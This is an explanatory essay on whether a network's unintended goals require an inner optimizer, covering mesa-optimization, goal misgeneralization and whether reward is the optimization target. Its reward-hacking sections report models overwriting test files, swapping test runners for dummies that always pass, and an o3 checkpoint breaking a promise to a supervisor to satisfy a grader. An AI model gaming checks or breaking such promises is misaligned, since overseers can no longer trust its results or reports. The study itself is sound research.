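# Must a Neural Network's Unintended Goal Come from an Inner Optimizer?

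## What does the claim say, and who holds it?

A neural network is a program that gets its behavior from training on examples rather than from instructions written by a programmer. Training adjusts the network until it does well on a measure that its developers chose. People who study AI safety worry that the finished network may competently pursue something other than that measure. The claim at issue is that the finished network must be one of two things. Either it simply minimizes its error on the measure, or it has become an inner optimizer, which is a network that searches among options for those that score high on an objective of its own.

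### Networks, losses and training

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) introduces neural networks with a small unit called a perceptron. The perceptron takes two numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. With both weights at 1 and the bias at −1.5, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the unit computes a logical AND. A neural network consists of many such units in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Each unit turns its total into an output using an activation function, which has to be nonlinear because a stack of linear layers can do no more than a single linear layer. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, but the units' outputs, called activations, still vary with the input.

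Perceptrons can form logic gates, and logic gates can form any program, so a large enough network can in principle run any program that a computer can. That program could be a search through possible plans, a table of stored answers, or a set of rules of thumb. The architecture does not determine which of these a given network runs.

A loss function measures how wrong an output is. In Hanada's example, a color picture of 100 by 100 pixels becomes 30,000 numbers, and the network has to turn them into 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. One simple loss is the squared difference between the right answer y and the network's output, (y − f(x; θ))², where x is the picture and θ stands for all the weights and biases. The training data are a finite sample, but developers also want the network to perform well on new pictures. They would therefore like to make the expected loss small, L(θ) = E[(y − f(x; θ))²],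 which is the average loss over the training distribution, the whole distribution from which the examples come. Suppose the sample contains several Siberian huskies with snow behind them. A network could then lower its loss a little by treating snow as a sign of a dog, and none of those pictures would be a counterexample to that rule.

Training looks for good weights by gradient descent. Hanada compares this to finding the lowest point of a landscape in the dark by letting a ball roll a little, stopping it, and letting it roll again. The ball's position represents the weights, and its height represents the loss. Each step changes every weight by the rule θᵢ → θᵢ − ε · ∂J/∂θᵢ, where J is the loss on the training data and ε, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If the steps are small enough, each one lowers the loss. The ball comes to rest in a local minimum, which may not be the lowest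 point overall.

A network that acts in an environment has a policy, which is the rule that determines its actions from its observations. Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of a loss, and training raises the policy's expected total reward. A language model is first trained with a loss that penalizes bad predictions of the next token (a word or part of one), but it also has a policy, since each token it outputs is a kind of action.

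Much of the evidence about what goes on inside networks comes from two methods. The first is the probe, a simple model that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activations. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) report in *The Persona Selection Model* that Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, uses probes for traits such as deception when it audits a model before release. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

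A causal intervention tests whether a network uses a representation. Researchers change the network's activations and check whether its behavior changes as their hypothesis predicts. Marks and colleagues describe a case in which researchers found a pattern of activity in OpenAI's GPT-4o that they called a "toxic persona" feature. By turning the feature up or down, they could amplify or suppress the model's misbehavior.

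### What makes a system an optimizer

The vocabulary of inner optimizers comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans, strategies or the like for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through possible weights for those with a low loss. So is a planning program that compares possible plans and picks the best one.

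Good results are not enough. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it runs no search. The optimizer in that story is the person who designed the cap and who searched through possible tools for one that would hold water. Hubinger and colleagues say much the same of image classifiers: training has optimized them for low error, but they do not in general optimize anything themselves. Whether a system counts depends on the algorithm it runs, and an observer who sees only inputs and outputs cannot read that off. (Some researchers prefer looser definitions, under which more systems qualify.)

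Training can therefore involve two optimizers. The training procedure is the base optimizer, and the loss or reward function it uses to choose between networks is the base objective. If the resulting network also runs a search, it is an inner optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek prefix for "below". They use the term for the network itself, not for a smaller agent inside it. The inner objective, or mesa-objective, is the criterion the network uses to choose among its own options. Programmers do not specify this objective; training produces it because it happened to give good results on the training distribution.

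A system's behavioral objective is the goal an observer would infer from what it does, regardless of what happens inside it. More exactly, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring objectives from behavior, would recover. Arguably everything has a behavioral objective, but some are uninformative, such as a bottle cap's objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

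A toy example from the same paper shows how the terms differ. An agent is trained in mazes where all the doors are red, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In these mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. The agent is then placed in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. It may go to the doors, get nowhere, or reliably walk to the red objects. In the last case, its behavioral objective is to reach red things, although the base objective was to reach doors. Researchers call this pattern goal misgeneralization: the agent remains competent in the new situation but pursues an unintended goal. Hubinger and colleagues use the example to illustrate a misaligned inner optimizer, but the agent's behavior alone does not prove that it contains one, because a fixed rule such as "turn toward red" might produce the same path.

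### The argument behind the claim

The argument that there are only two possibilities can be reconstructed in four steps. The writers who come close to this claim each commit to only part of it.

1. Training yields a network that does what lowers expected loss.
2. If a network departs from this competently and systematically, the departure shows that it has another goal.
3. Pursuing a goal takes an optimizer, a system that searches for options that score high on an objective it represents.
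4. So any goal other than low loss comes from an inner optimizer.

Step 1 raises the question of whether a network trained to lower its loss also aims at low loss. A network can produce outputs that score well without having a good score as its goal, just as the cap holds water without trying to. Even the modest reading of the step, that the outputs score as well as possible, is an idealization. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that, because of limits on data, computing power and what a network can represent, a trained model almost surely does not satisfy its objective.

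Step 2 depends on the words "competently and systematically", because a system may also fail to do what was intended through incompetence. That kind of failure gives no reason to credit the system with another goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) asks whether capable models will tend to optimize effectively for the wrong goal or pursue the right goal ineffectively. Step 2 also assumes that the goal belongs to the network rather than to its current situation, so it depends on whether a network's goal can change with its context. It matters, too, which tests could distinguish a stable goal from an apparent one.

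Most of the disagreement is about step 3. Whether that step holds depends in part on what counts as an optimizer. The other questions are why competent pursuit of a wrong goal should need inner search at all, whether a collection of rules could pursue the wrong goal, and whether stored answers could replace search. Studies of language models and of networks trained on chess and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban are also relevant, since they show what kinds of computation training actually produces.

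Step 4 follows if the other three hold. If one of them fails, the conclusion might still be true, but it would need a different argument. Both possibilities can hold at once, because an inner optimizer could have an objective that agrees with the base objective everywhere. Hubinger and colleagues call this robust alignment. The dispute is over whether some cases fit neither possibility.

### Who comes close to it

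A forum post from 2023, *No, really, it predicts next tokens*, comes about as close as anything to the claim. Its author, who disclaims any expertise in the field, is responding to remarks by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. The post covers large language models and mostly leaves aside fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The author thinks that training has shaped every part of such a model for one task, and that "it predicts next tokens" is the best possible description of it.

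The author calls the underlying model That-Which-Predicts and the characters that speak through it masks. Masks can have goals. The predictor outputs whatever text the mask would write, whether that text is intended to be nice to people or to take over the world, and never departs from the mask's character for purposes of its own. Suppose the predictor were certain that it would be shut off forever unless its next token was "no", while the mask would answer with a line from a Rick Astley song. On this account, the model would output the first token of the song and be shut off.

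In this picture, the goals, some of them dangerous, belong to the characters, and the model enacts a character by predicting its words. The author expects fine-tuning mainly to change how likely each character is, biasing prediction only slightly and adding no new underlying goal. The only other thing the post mentions that could pull the output away from prediction is an inner optimizer, which appears in a footnote. The author thinks one is unlikely when a model trains as a single whole on a fixed body of text that its own outputs cannot affect, but is less confident about systems that learn by interacting with the world. The post comes close to the dichotomy because it does not separately consider rules of thumb that work on familiar text and misfire elsewhere.

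In the comments on the post, the author explained more fully that a goal outside the mask could affect behavior only by making the output differ from what the mask would write, and that training would have removed such differences. This argument depends heavily on step 1 and is weakest outside the training distribution. One commenter asked what the "right" next token is for an input unlike anything in the model's training data, and the author agreed that the point needed clarifying. Another commenter argued that some thinking is too hard to do without an inner optimizer, regardless of the argument about masks.

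A reader also tried the Rick Astley case on ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported that the answer was "no" about two thirds of the time. Others replied that the model had probably taken the threat as an order to ignore its earlier instructions, or that the mask did not want to die. Both replies make the result consistent with the theory, which suggests that a single output of this kind is a weak test of it.

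The author conceded that the underlying model might plan how to predict the next token well, separately from any mask. The author also thought it possible, but unlikely, that the model follows a goal that matches prediction on nearly all inputs but differs from it on rare ones.

Other writers emphasize inner optimizers in a way that comes close to the claim. *Institutional AI* (2026) calls it a fundamental structural challenge that learned models become internal optimizers whose objectives diverge from the training goals. This description gives one way a diverging goal could arise but doesn't rule out others. The field's shorthand may encourage readers to think there are no others. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger contrasted the loss function with "the actual objective" that a model might end up pursuing, which he called the mesa-objective. A listener could easily conclude that every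 goal a model has is a mesa-objective.

Hubinger has been more guarded in writing. The post *Malign generalization without internal search* denies that harmful generalization must come from a misaligned internal search. Hubinger replied in the comments that optimization still seemed necessary for capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk, and added, "I remain pretty uncertain about that." His reply is a restricted form of step 3, since it concerns dangerous capabilities rather than every goal.

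The debate now often concerns AI assistants and the characters they present. Marks and colleagues describe a spectrum of views. At one end is the "masked shoggoth", named for an alien creature with tentacles, in which the language model has goals of its own and plays the assistant only as a means to them. At the other end is the "operating system" view, in which the model is a neutral simulation engine and only the characters it simulates have agency. An intermediate view adds a "router", a mechanism that selects which character to enact. Training for user engagement might produce a router that keeps switching to whichever character holds the user's attention. The system would then push toward engagement even though no character had that aim, and the router itself might be simple pattern matching. Marks and colleagues do not know which view is right, and they say their list is not exhaustive.

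Hubinger and colleagues did not assert the dichotomy in 2019 either. They wrote that there "need not always be a mesa-objective", since the algorithm that training finds will not always perform optimization, and they used the neutral term "learned algorithm" for the general case. They thought many models of that time were more likely to be networks of highly tuned heuristics than optimizers. Their analogy with evolution also allows for systems that do not optimize. Plants, as they put it, are not trying to achieve anything and merely carry out heuristics that evolution selected, whereas human brains also run goal-directed searches.

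They did assume that search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives. In a footnote they call this assumption reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary, and also whether it is sufficient. Step 3 is false if search is not necessary, because a network could then have a coherent goal without being an inner optimizer. And if search is not sufficient, finding it inside a network would not show that the network has one coherent goal.

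## Does a network trained to lower its loss aim at low loss?

A network can be called a minimizer of its loss in two senses. In the weak sense, its outputs score well because training adjusted its weights until they did. In the strong sense, it represents its own loss or reward and chooses outputs to improve it. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar distinction between a system's purpose and its goal. Every trained network has a purpose, which is the job that training shaped it for, but it may not have a goal, which is something the network itself optimizes for.

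An image classifier can be a loss minimizer in only the weak sense. Separate code computes the loss during training, and the classifier does not receive it as an input. The classifier can therefore have a very low expected loss without containing a representation of loss.

A network would aim at low loss in the strong sense if it predicted the loss for each of several candidate answers and returned the one with the lowest predicted loss. Such a network would be an inner optimizer by the 2019 definition, because it would search among options using an objective that it represents, in this case its own loss.

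The two options in the dichotomy therefore overlap. In the strong sense of "minimizes its loss", the first option is a special case of the second, so the claim becomes that every trained network is an inner optimizer. The image classifier is a counterexample. In the weak sense, the first option includes every network that trained well, whatever goals it may have, and implies nothing about what the network will do on unfamiliar inputs.

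### What the training optimum leaves open

The weak sense can be made exact. With a finite set of possible inputs, the expected loss of a function f is

L(f) = Σₓ p(x) · ℓ(f(x), y(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of input x in the training distribution, y(x) is the right answer, and ℓ is the penalty for a given output. The training optimum is f* = argmin L(f), a function with the lowest possible expected loss. If the network can represent any function, f* must give a lowest-penalty answer on every input with p(x) > 0. Where p(x) = 0, the term is zero whatever f does. Two functions that agree on all the covered inputs therefore have the same expected loss, even if they disagree everywhere else. Which of them training produces depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the tendencies of gradient descent, because the loss itself does not favor either.

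In reinforcement learning, the corresponding optimum is π* = argmax E[Σₜ rₜ], the policy with the highest expected total reward, where rₜ is the reward at step t. Here the policy partly determines which situations arise. The optimum also does not specify what the agent would do in situations it never gets into.

The red-door maze from the 2019 paper is a simple example of this. Suppose there are 1,000 training mazes, each with one red door and nothing else red, and a reward of 1 for reaching the door. At least three rules earn the full reward in training, but they lead to different behavior when the door is blue and a red object is elsewhere in the maze.

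| Rule | Average reward with red doors | Average reward with blue doors and red objects |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the door | 1 | 1 |
| Go to the red thing | 1 | 0 |
| Go to the door if it is red, otherwise stand still | 1 | 0 |

Training on a million more mazes with red doors would leave the three rules tied, because all three earn the same reward in every such maze. To break the tie, the developers would have to change the distribution of mazes. Suppose that one training maze in 1,000 has a blue door and a red object. "Go to the door" still has an expected reward of 1, while "go to the red thing" drops to 0.999. But the probability that a sample of 1,000 mazes contains no such maze is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and in that case the rules would still tie on the data the agent saw.

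An agent that follows the second rule is a perfect reward maximizer in the weak sense, but in the new mazes it competently goes to the wrong place. Researchers have seen the same pattern in trained game-playing agents. The tie explains why the agent can end up with the wrong rule, but it doesn't show whether the agent follows that rule by planning or by habit.

### Three sources of departure

A network's behavior can fail to achieve low loss because its training was unfinished or imperfect, and gradient descent did not reach weights with a lower loss. The resulting errors can occur on ordinary inputs and need not follow a pattern that looks like a goal.

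Departures can also occur where the training data don't determine the network's behavior, as in the mazes with blue doors. In these cases, training may have succeeded completely as measured by the loss. Some of these failures, such as walking to red objects, look like pursuing a goal, while others, such as standing still, do not.

Finally, the network may be pursuing another goal, meaning it selects its actions by some criterion other than the base objective. This can occur together with either of the other two sources of departure. For example, an inner optimizer that seeks red things departs from the base objective because the data left its goal undetermined. If some training mazes had contained blue doors, the same agent would have lost reward in them, and its surviving training would have been a sign that the training was imperfect. The dichotomy wrongly classes every departure as the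 third kind.

### Would perfect training be enough?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020) that inner optimizers are a separate problem from outer misalignment only when training is imperfect. He calls a training setup "outer aligned" if every system that performs well in training also performs well in deployment. Suppose training produces a policy that contains a malicious inner optimizer. If that policy is optimal for the training objective, then a malicious policy gets the best possible score on the objective, so the setup was not outer aligned. If the policy is not optimal, then training failed to find a better one.

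Wentworth's examples come from evolution. Contraceptive pills did not exist in the environment where humans evolved, so wanting them did not reduce reproduction there. This is an example of a mismatch between training and deployment. Masturbation was available all along and presumably wasted some effort, but evolution never removed it, so it is an example of imperfect optimization.

The argument is valid, as the formula for L(f) shows. If the penalty is right and p(x) is above zero for every input that will occur in deployment, an exact optimum behaves correctly on all of them, even if it contains an inner optimizer with a strange goal. This holds even if the inner optimizer behaves well during training and plans to misbehave once deployed, because the training distribution would have to include the situations in which it would misbehave.

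But both premises are hard to satisfy. A commenter objected that training environments can never match deployment exactly, so nearly every failure would count as a failure of outer alignment. Wentworth replied that the environments don't have to be identical as long as the training method generalizes across the differences that matter, and gave learning causal structure as an example. Hubinger answered that his definition of outer alignment concerns only the objective, and takes the expectation over all possible data rather than the training data.

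Full optimization is just as demanding. Suppose an error has a loss of 1, and training brings the expected loss to within one millionth of the optimum. The network could still be wrong on one input in a million, which is about 1,000 errors in a billion requests. A low average loss doesn't guarantee that those errors will be harmless.

After the discussion, Wentworth restated the argument to say that the right objective, full optimization and no generalization error together imply an aligned system. In this version, generalization error is a separate problem that arises with or without an inner optimizer. For example, a virus that optimizes nothing may spread well among the rodents of one Pacific island but badly on the mainland. Inner optimizers are a distinct problem only insofar as they exploit flaws in the training process, as some gene variants do when they raise their own odds of being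 inherited while harming the organism.

That conclusion counts against the dichotomy, since it allows a fully trained system without an inner optimizer to go wrong in new conditions. I think it also slightly understates the role of inner optimizers.

When generalization fails, a system that plans may do more damage than one that follows a rule, because it can still pursue the wrong outcome competently.

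### Turner's argument about reward

The strong sense of "loss minimizer" has been debated most fully in reinforcement learning, where the question is whether an agent trained with reward comes to want reward. *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, a forum post, describes the usual procedure. The model acts through a number of episodes, a reward function then scores the actions, and gradient descent changes the weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The model never receives the score. The post therefore rejects the common picture of a dog that learns to sit because it likes biscuits. Its closer analogy is to ask 100 dogs to sit and breed only from those that do, without giving any dog a biscuit.

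*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning agents will probably not make reward their main aim. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets lots of reward and reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. For example, it would choose getting the reward for eating pizza without eating any over eating pizza without reward. The definition concerns choices, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward or searching for it. This makes the definition broader than the strong sense of "loss minimizer".

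Turner's central argument uses the example of a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do this, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that the button causes these updates. Turner asks why it would then seize the button, when training has strengthened computations for handling trash and none that aim at button presses. A robot that cares about clean floors even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would change what the robot cares about.

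Selecting agents for high reward neither favors agents that pursue reward nor rules them out. Turner answers the objection that training should produce reward seekers by pointing to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that pursue it. Selection for reward is equally strong selection for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the goal or reaching the only red object. As in the red-door maze, several rules tie, and "seek reward" is one more rule that gets full reward.

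Another objection cites theorems guaranteeing that certain algorithms find the policy with the highest reward. The theorems apply only if the algorithm takes account of every state. Turner points out that if the guarantee held for people, their learning would force them to travel across the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. Real agents do not explore every state, and many would destroy themselves if they tried.

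Turner limits the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without giving it a built-in model of its environment. Turner also acknowledges that training on many different tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, could favor thoughts about reward, because these could be useful in every task, while each task's specialized computations are strengthened only by that task. Turner had not yet analyzed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model.

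### Replies from Gwern and the 2019 authors

The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that even a model-free method can produce a policy that optimizes reward. Suppose a network must choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to choose left. If the experimenter stops training and swaps the levers, it keeps choosing left, so reward was not its target. A second network has memory and sees its past rewards, and the experimenter swaps the levers from time to time during its training. If the experimenter swaps them again after training ends, this network chooses the wrong lever a few times, gets no reward, and switches, even though its weights are fixed. In effect, it has learned to estimate whether a swap has occurred and to choose the lever that is more likely to give a reward.

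Gwern concludes that the answer depends on the network, its inputs, the environment and the amount of training, rather than on the name of the algorithm. Turner's argument is therefore not a general law. The example, however, requires giving the network its rewards as an input, which the usual procedure described above does not do.

Gwern adds that a rule requiring much less computation can replace the learned estimate: repeat the last choice while it brings reward, and switch when it stops doing so. Such a rule tracks reward as a thermostat tracks temperature, without comparing possible futures. A network could therefore follow its reward signal without being an inner optimizer under the 2019 definition.

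Some of the disagreement is about which systems to call reward optimizers. Gwern includes AlphaZero, a game-playing program with a hand-coded search over future moves. Turner reserves the term for systems whose behavior comes mostly from explicit search on an explicit reward criterion, and he does not include AlphaZero.

Hubinger replied that the 2019 paper had already made this point, stating plainly that nobody knew how to get an agent that actually optimizes a specified reward function. By 2022, he said, most serious alignment researchers understood this. Turner answered that the paper still calls reward an "objective", which encourages people to treat it as a description of what the agent is for. He sees reward as a source of updates to the network, not a kind of goal. Chris van Merwijk, who wrote the paper with Hubinger, thought this was a difference in terminology, since both sides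 describe the same mechanism. Both sides accept that training on a reward does not by itself produce an agent that aims at it, and this agreement matters more for the dichotomy than who made the point first.

### What reward hacking shows

By 2025 language models were often "reward hacking", for instance by writing code that returned the answers a test expected instead of solving the problem. Many people asked Turner whether this refuted the 2022 essay. Turner replied in a later essay that "reward hacking" covers two behaviors. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to produce outputs that score well. In reward optimization, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function. Turner regards nearly all the observed cases as specification gaming, and cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged Claude toward modifying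 its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

Turner nevertheless now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. In his earlier essay, he assumed that an agent would form other values before it learned what reward was. But language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. They may also have learned the stereotype that clever AIs pursue reward from their training text. Turner still predicts that standard reinforcement learning will not produce a system that both tries to influence the reward signal and chooses reward over task completion more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.

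The distinction matters to the dichotomy because specification gaming requires only that a network produce outputs that a flawed test accepts, which a learned trick can do. A commenter questioned whether the distinction has much practical importance, since the two kinds of system behave alike unless they get a chance to alter the stored reward.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov tested how far such tricks generalize. They trained two open-weight language models, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120b, on existing and new coding tasks whose tests a model could cheat, and tried to ensure that no single trick would work on every task. The models had to discover the hacks during reinforcement learning, whereas earlier experiments had often given models documents describing possible hacks.

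Both models learned to cheat reliably. They overwrote test files, copied expected outputs and created objects that count as equal to anything. They even found a nearly universal trick of replacing the programs that run the tests with dummies that always report success. GPT-OSS often wrote something like "let's cheat" before it began, but Kimi never did.

The trained models also cheated more often than the originals on several unfamiliar tests, including one in which they played against a strong chess program. In a task about using more processors than the rules allowed, a trained model found a hack that the researchers had not expected. It did long calculations before the timer started.

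In other tasks the models explored surprisingly little. In one maze task, the model could have found the reward function by looking through the files. It usually did not look, but when it did, it exploited the function successfully. In a number-guessing task, both models took the most highly rewarded action once they came across it, but they seldom explored enough to find it. Often a model tried the first exploit it thought of and then stopped.

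Yudelson and Ivanov also found almost no wider misalignment. Scores stayed near zero on tests of behavior such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before the training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Black and colleagues, 2026) had also reported consistent reward hacking in open models, but with wider misalignment in some tests.

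Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models acquired a set of hacking strategies and a slight drive to use them, rather than a general drive toward reward. They argue that a general drive should have raised cheating fairly evenly wherever there was a reward to game. That inference is not secure, because a model could want a high score and still be poor at exploring, and the training included a slight penalty for length that may have discouraged exploration. Nearly all the training tasks were also about software, and they acknowledge that a longer or better-tuned run might have produced more consistent reward seeking.

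### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A different kind of experiment gives more support to the idea of a general tendency. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. (The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs.) To measure it, they make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents. One copy learns that the grader prefers a certain style of code and that users prefer the opposite style. The other copy learns the reverse. If f is the style, G the grader and D the other party, the measure is

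gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f),

where R is how often the model uses style f. A large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Setting the two parties against each other matters because a model might otherwise adopt the grader's style on the assumption that users would like it too.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to two reward-hacking models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained from GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5. They do not say whether these are the models in Yudelson and Ivanov's post. On short programming tasks, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi. The documents never mentioned the hacks the models had learned, so Højmark and colleagues infer that the models have a broad tendency to satisfy the grader rather than a set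 of narrow tricks.

The two interpretations are more compatible than they seem. A model may readily adopt a style it believes the grader likes, which takes no exploration, yet make little effort to find a hidden flaw in an unfamiliar task. The large gaps also appeared in coding, which is close to what the models had trained on. The results fit a model that seeks apparent success where it can easily tell what counts as success. They are weaker evidence that it would pursue reward wherever it is available.

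This tendency can also arise without deliberately hackable training. Højmark and colleagues also tested checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the work only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. This evidence comes from a single training run, and mostly from short tasks.

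Such a model comes closer to the strong sense of "loss minimizer" than anything in Turner's trash robot example, because a belief about the grader changes what it does. But the measure does not show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, or whether it uses search. In a shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a late checkpoint is asked for a random odd number, is also given a stray block of data describing a grader that rewards even numbers, and answers 4. To do that, the model has to represent what the grader rewards and act on it, but it does not have to compare plans.

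## Does the answer depend on what counts as an optimizer?

The o3 checkpoint that answered 4 acted on a belief about its grader. Whether that makes it an inner optimizer depends on how the term is defined. Step 3 of the argument, that pursuing a goal requires an optimizer, also depends on the definition. If the definition is so loose that everything counts as an optimizer, the step is always true, while a strict definition makes it much easier to refute.

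### A calculator with an objective

On the loosest definition, a system is an optimizer if its outputs maximize something. Every system passes. If a system returns g(x) when given the input x, define

U(x, a) = 1 if a = g(x), and 0 otherwise.

The system then always chooses the output a with the highest U. A calculator given 7 × 8 displays 56, and its U is 1 for 56 and 0 for every other number. A faulty calculator that displays 57 also maximizes its own U. Under this definition the dichotomy cannot be false, but it is useless for prediction, because nobody can write down U without knowing what the calculator will display.

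Matthew Barnett, who wrote *Malign generalization without internal search*, used the calculator to make this point to Hubinger. Barnett also imagined a person instructed to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One could say that person has a single strange objective covering both cases, but it seems more natural to just state the instructions. Hubinger replied that objectives with several parts are quite natural, and that a fixed rule for switching between them would be easy to interpret. He was more concerned about agents whose objective changes in a feedback loop with their own optimization, as he thinks happens in humans.

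The disagreement is partly one of degree. A two-part objective can be far shorter than a list of everything an agent does, in which case it helps predict new behavior, but an objective with a separate clause for every input does not help predict it.

The 2019 definition is much stricter because it requires an internal search and an explicitly represented objective. On AXRP, Hubinger defended it by saying that a search selects strongly for outputs that meet its criterion. The criterion therefore becomes "an objective of sorts", and people need it to be one they like.

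Under this definition, a single network that competently pursued a wrong goal without searching would refute step 3. Barnett's candidate is a small network trained in mazes with chests and keys, where going to the nearest key is a good way to earn reward. The network could follow a wall until a key comes into view and then move toward it. Barnett describes what such a network could do, but does not report finding this inside one.

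Even this program compares moves at the end, when it takes the one with the highest score. If that is a search, then an image classifier that picks the label with the highest score is searching too. Anyone using the strict definition therefore also has to decide how much comparison is enough to count as search. *Searching for Search* (2022) grants that there are clear examples of search, but concludes from the variety of possible algorithms that "we don't even know what 'search' is".

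### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to the original work on inner optimizers, alignment researcher Abram Demski splits optimization into two kinds. A selection process tries candidates, gets feedback on how good each one is, and outputs a single choice. A control process has only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses its sensors to adjust its course, but it follows only one path and gets no feedback on the others.

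The 2019 definition includes selection and excludes control. It therefore leaves out plants, and it might also leave out a guided missile that tracks its target with a simple model of the world and calculates its course from a formula. Such a missile would represent its objective and work out how to achieve it, yet it would have no goal in the 2019 sense because it compares no candidates. (Demski is not sure that actual missiles work this way.)

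A chess program belongs to both categories. It is a controller because each move changes the rest of the game, and it chooses its moves by searching. The search can only find moves that look good in the program's model, but the program's success as a controller depends on how those moves work in the real game.

Demski could not find a clean boundary between selection and control. A chess search counts as selection even though it relies on rough evaluations of positions, so selection doesn't require perfect feedback. Defining selection as a process in which only the final result matters also fails, because natural selection doesn't fit that description well. Demski ends by suggesting that the two terms may describe ways of analyzing a system more than kinds of system.

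The distinction still exposes a gap in step 3, because a controller could steer powerfully toward the wrong outcome without any search. Demski thinks the result might be severe misalignment, though not a betrayal the system had explicitly planned.

### Search as general problem solving

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov uses "search" for what Demski calls selection, and treats a process as more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. Wentworth defines search differently in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). A general-purpose search takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Its key property is that it can be retargeted, meaning that if it is given a different goal, it returns a plan for that one.

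The route-finding algorithm A* is a search on both definitions. It keeps a list of partial routes and repeatedly extends the one with the lowest

f = g + h,

where g is the distance covered so far and h is an estimate of the distance left, such as the length of a straight line. Suppose one partial route has covered 100 kilometers and has about 60 left, while another has covered 80 and has about 100 left. A* extends the first, because 160 is less than 180. It compares many partial routes, and it accepts any start and end point on the map.

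The definitions differ on whether human planning counts as search. Wentworth describes someone planning a trip to the grocery store. The person first looks for a free slot in the calendar, then picks a store near wherever they will be. They also choose a time toward the end of the day so they can take frozen food straight home. This reasoning, which Wentworth considers search, rules out large groups of plans without examining complete plans one by one. Vendrov estimates that people directly evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities on a hard problem, while A* typically evaluates millions, and so calls human reasoning "not very search-like".

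Vendrov objected that Wentworth's definition of search seems to cover Gauss-Jordan elimination, a method of solving linear equations. Given x + y = 5 and x − y = 1, the method adds the equations to get 2x = 6, so x = 3 and y = 2. It can also solve an optimization problem, finding the line that best fits a set of points, without evaluating any other line along the way. Wentworth answered that search excludes methods specific to a small number of problems.

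Oliver Sourbut made a similar objection to Wentworth's definition and suggested that a proper search must involve evaluating proposals. A skilled person might propose a single method, judge that it will work and stop. Sourbut still counts this as a search, because the person could have rejected the method and proposed another.

### Goals that help an observer predict

Taking the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance means treating a system as having goals because doing so predicts what it will do, whatever its mechanism. This can avoid the calculator problem if we require the attributed goal to predict better than a plain description of the mechanism does.

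The four approaches classify familiar cases differently.

| System | 2019 definition | Selection or control | General problem solving | Intentional stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Not an optimizer | Control | No | Works, but adds little |
| A* route-finding | Optimizer | Selection | Yes, for routes | Predicts a short route |
| Gauss-Jordan elimination | Not an optimizer | Neither fits well | Disputed | Adds little |
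| Human choosing lunch | Depends on how the person chooses | Control, often with selection inside | Yes | Very useful |

Suppose one person choosing lunch compares soup with salad, while another buys the usual sandwich out of habit. An observer can predict both fairly well by assuming that they want lunch, but only the first is comparing options. Step 3 is nearly a matter of definition if "optimizer" means anything whose behavior can be usefully predicted by assuming it has a goal. If an optimizer has to compare options, the second person is a problem for step 3, because assuming a goal predicts their behavior even though they aren't an optimizer.

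### Are humans inner optimizers?

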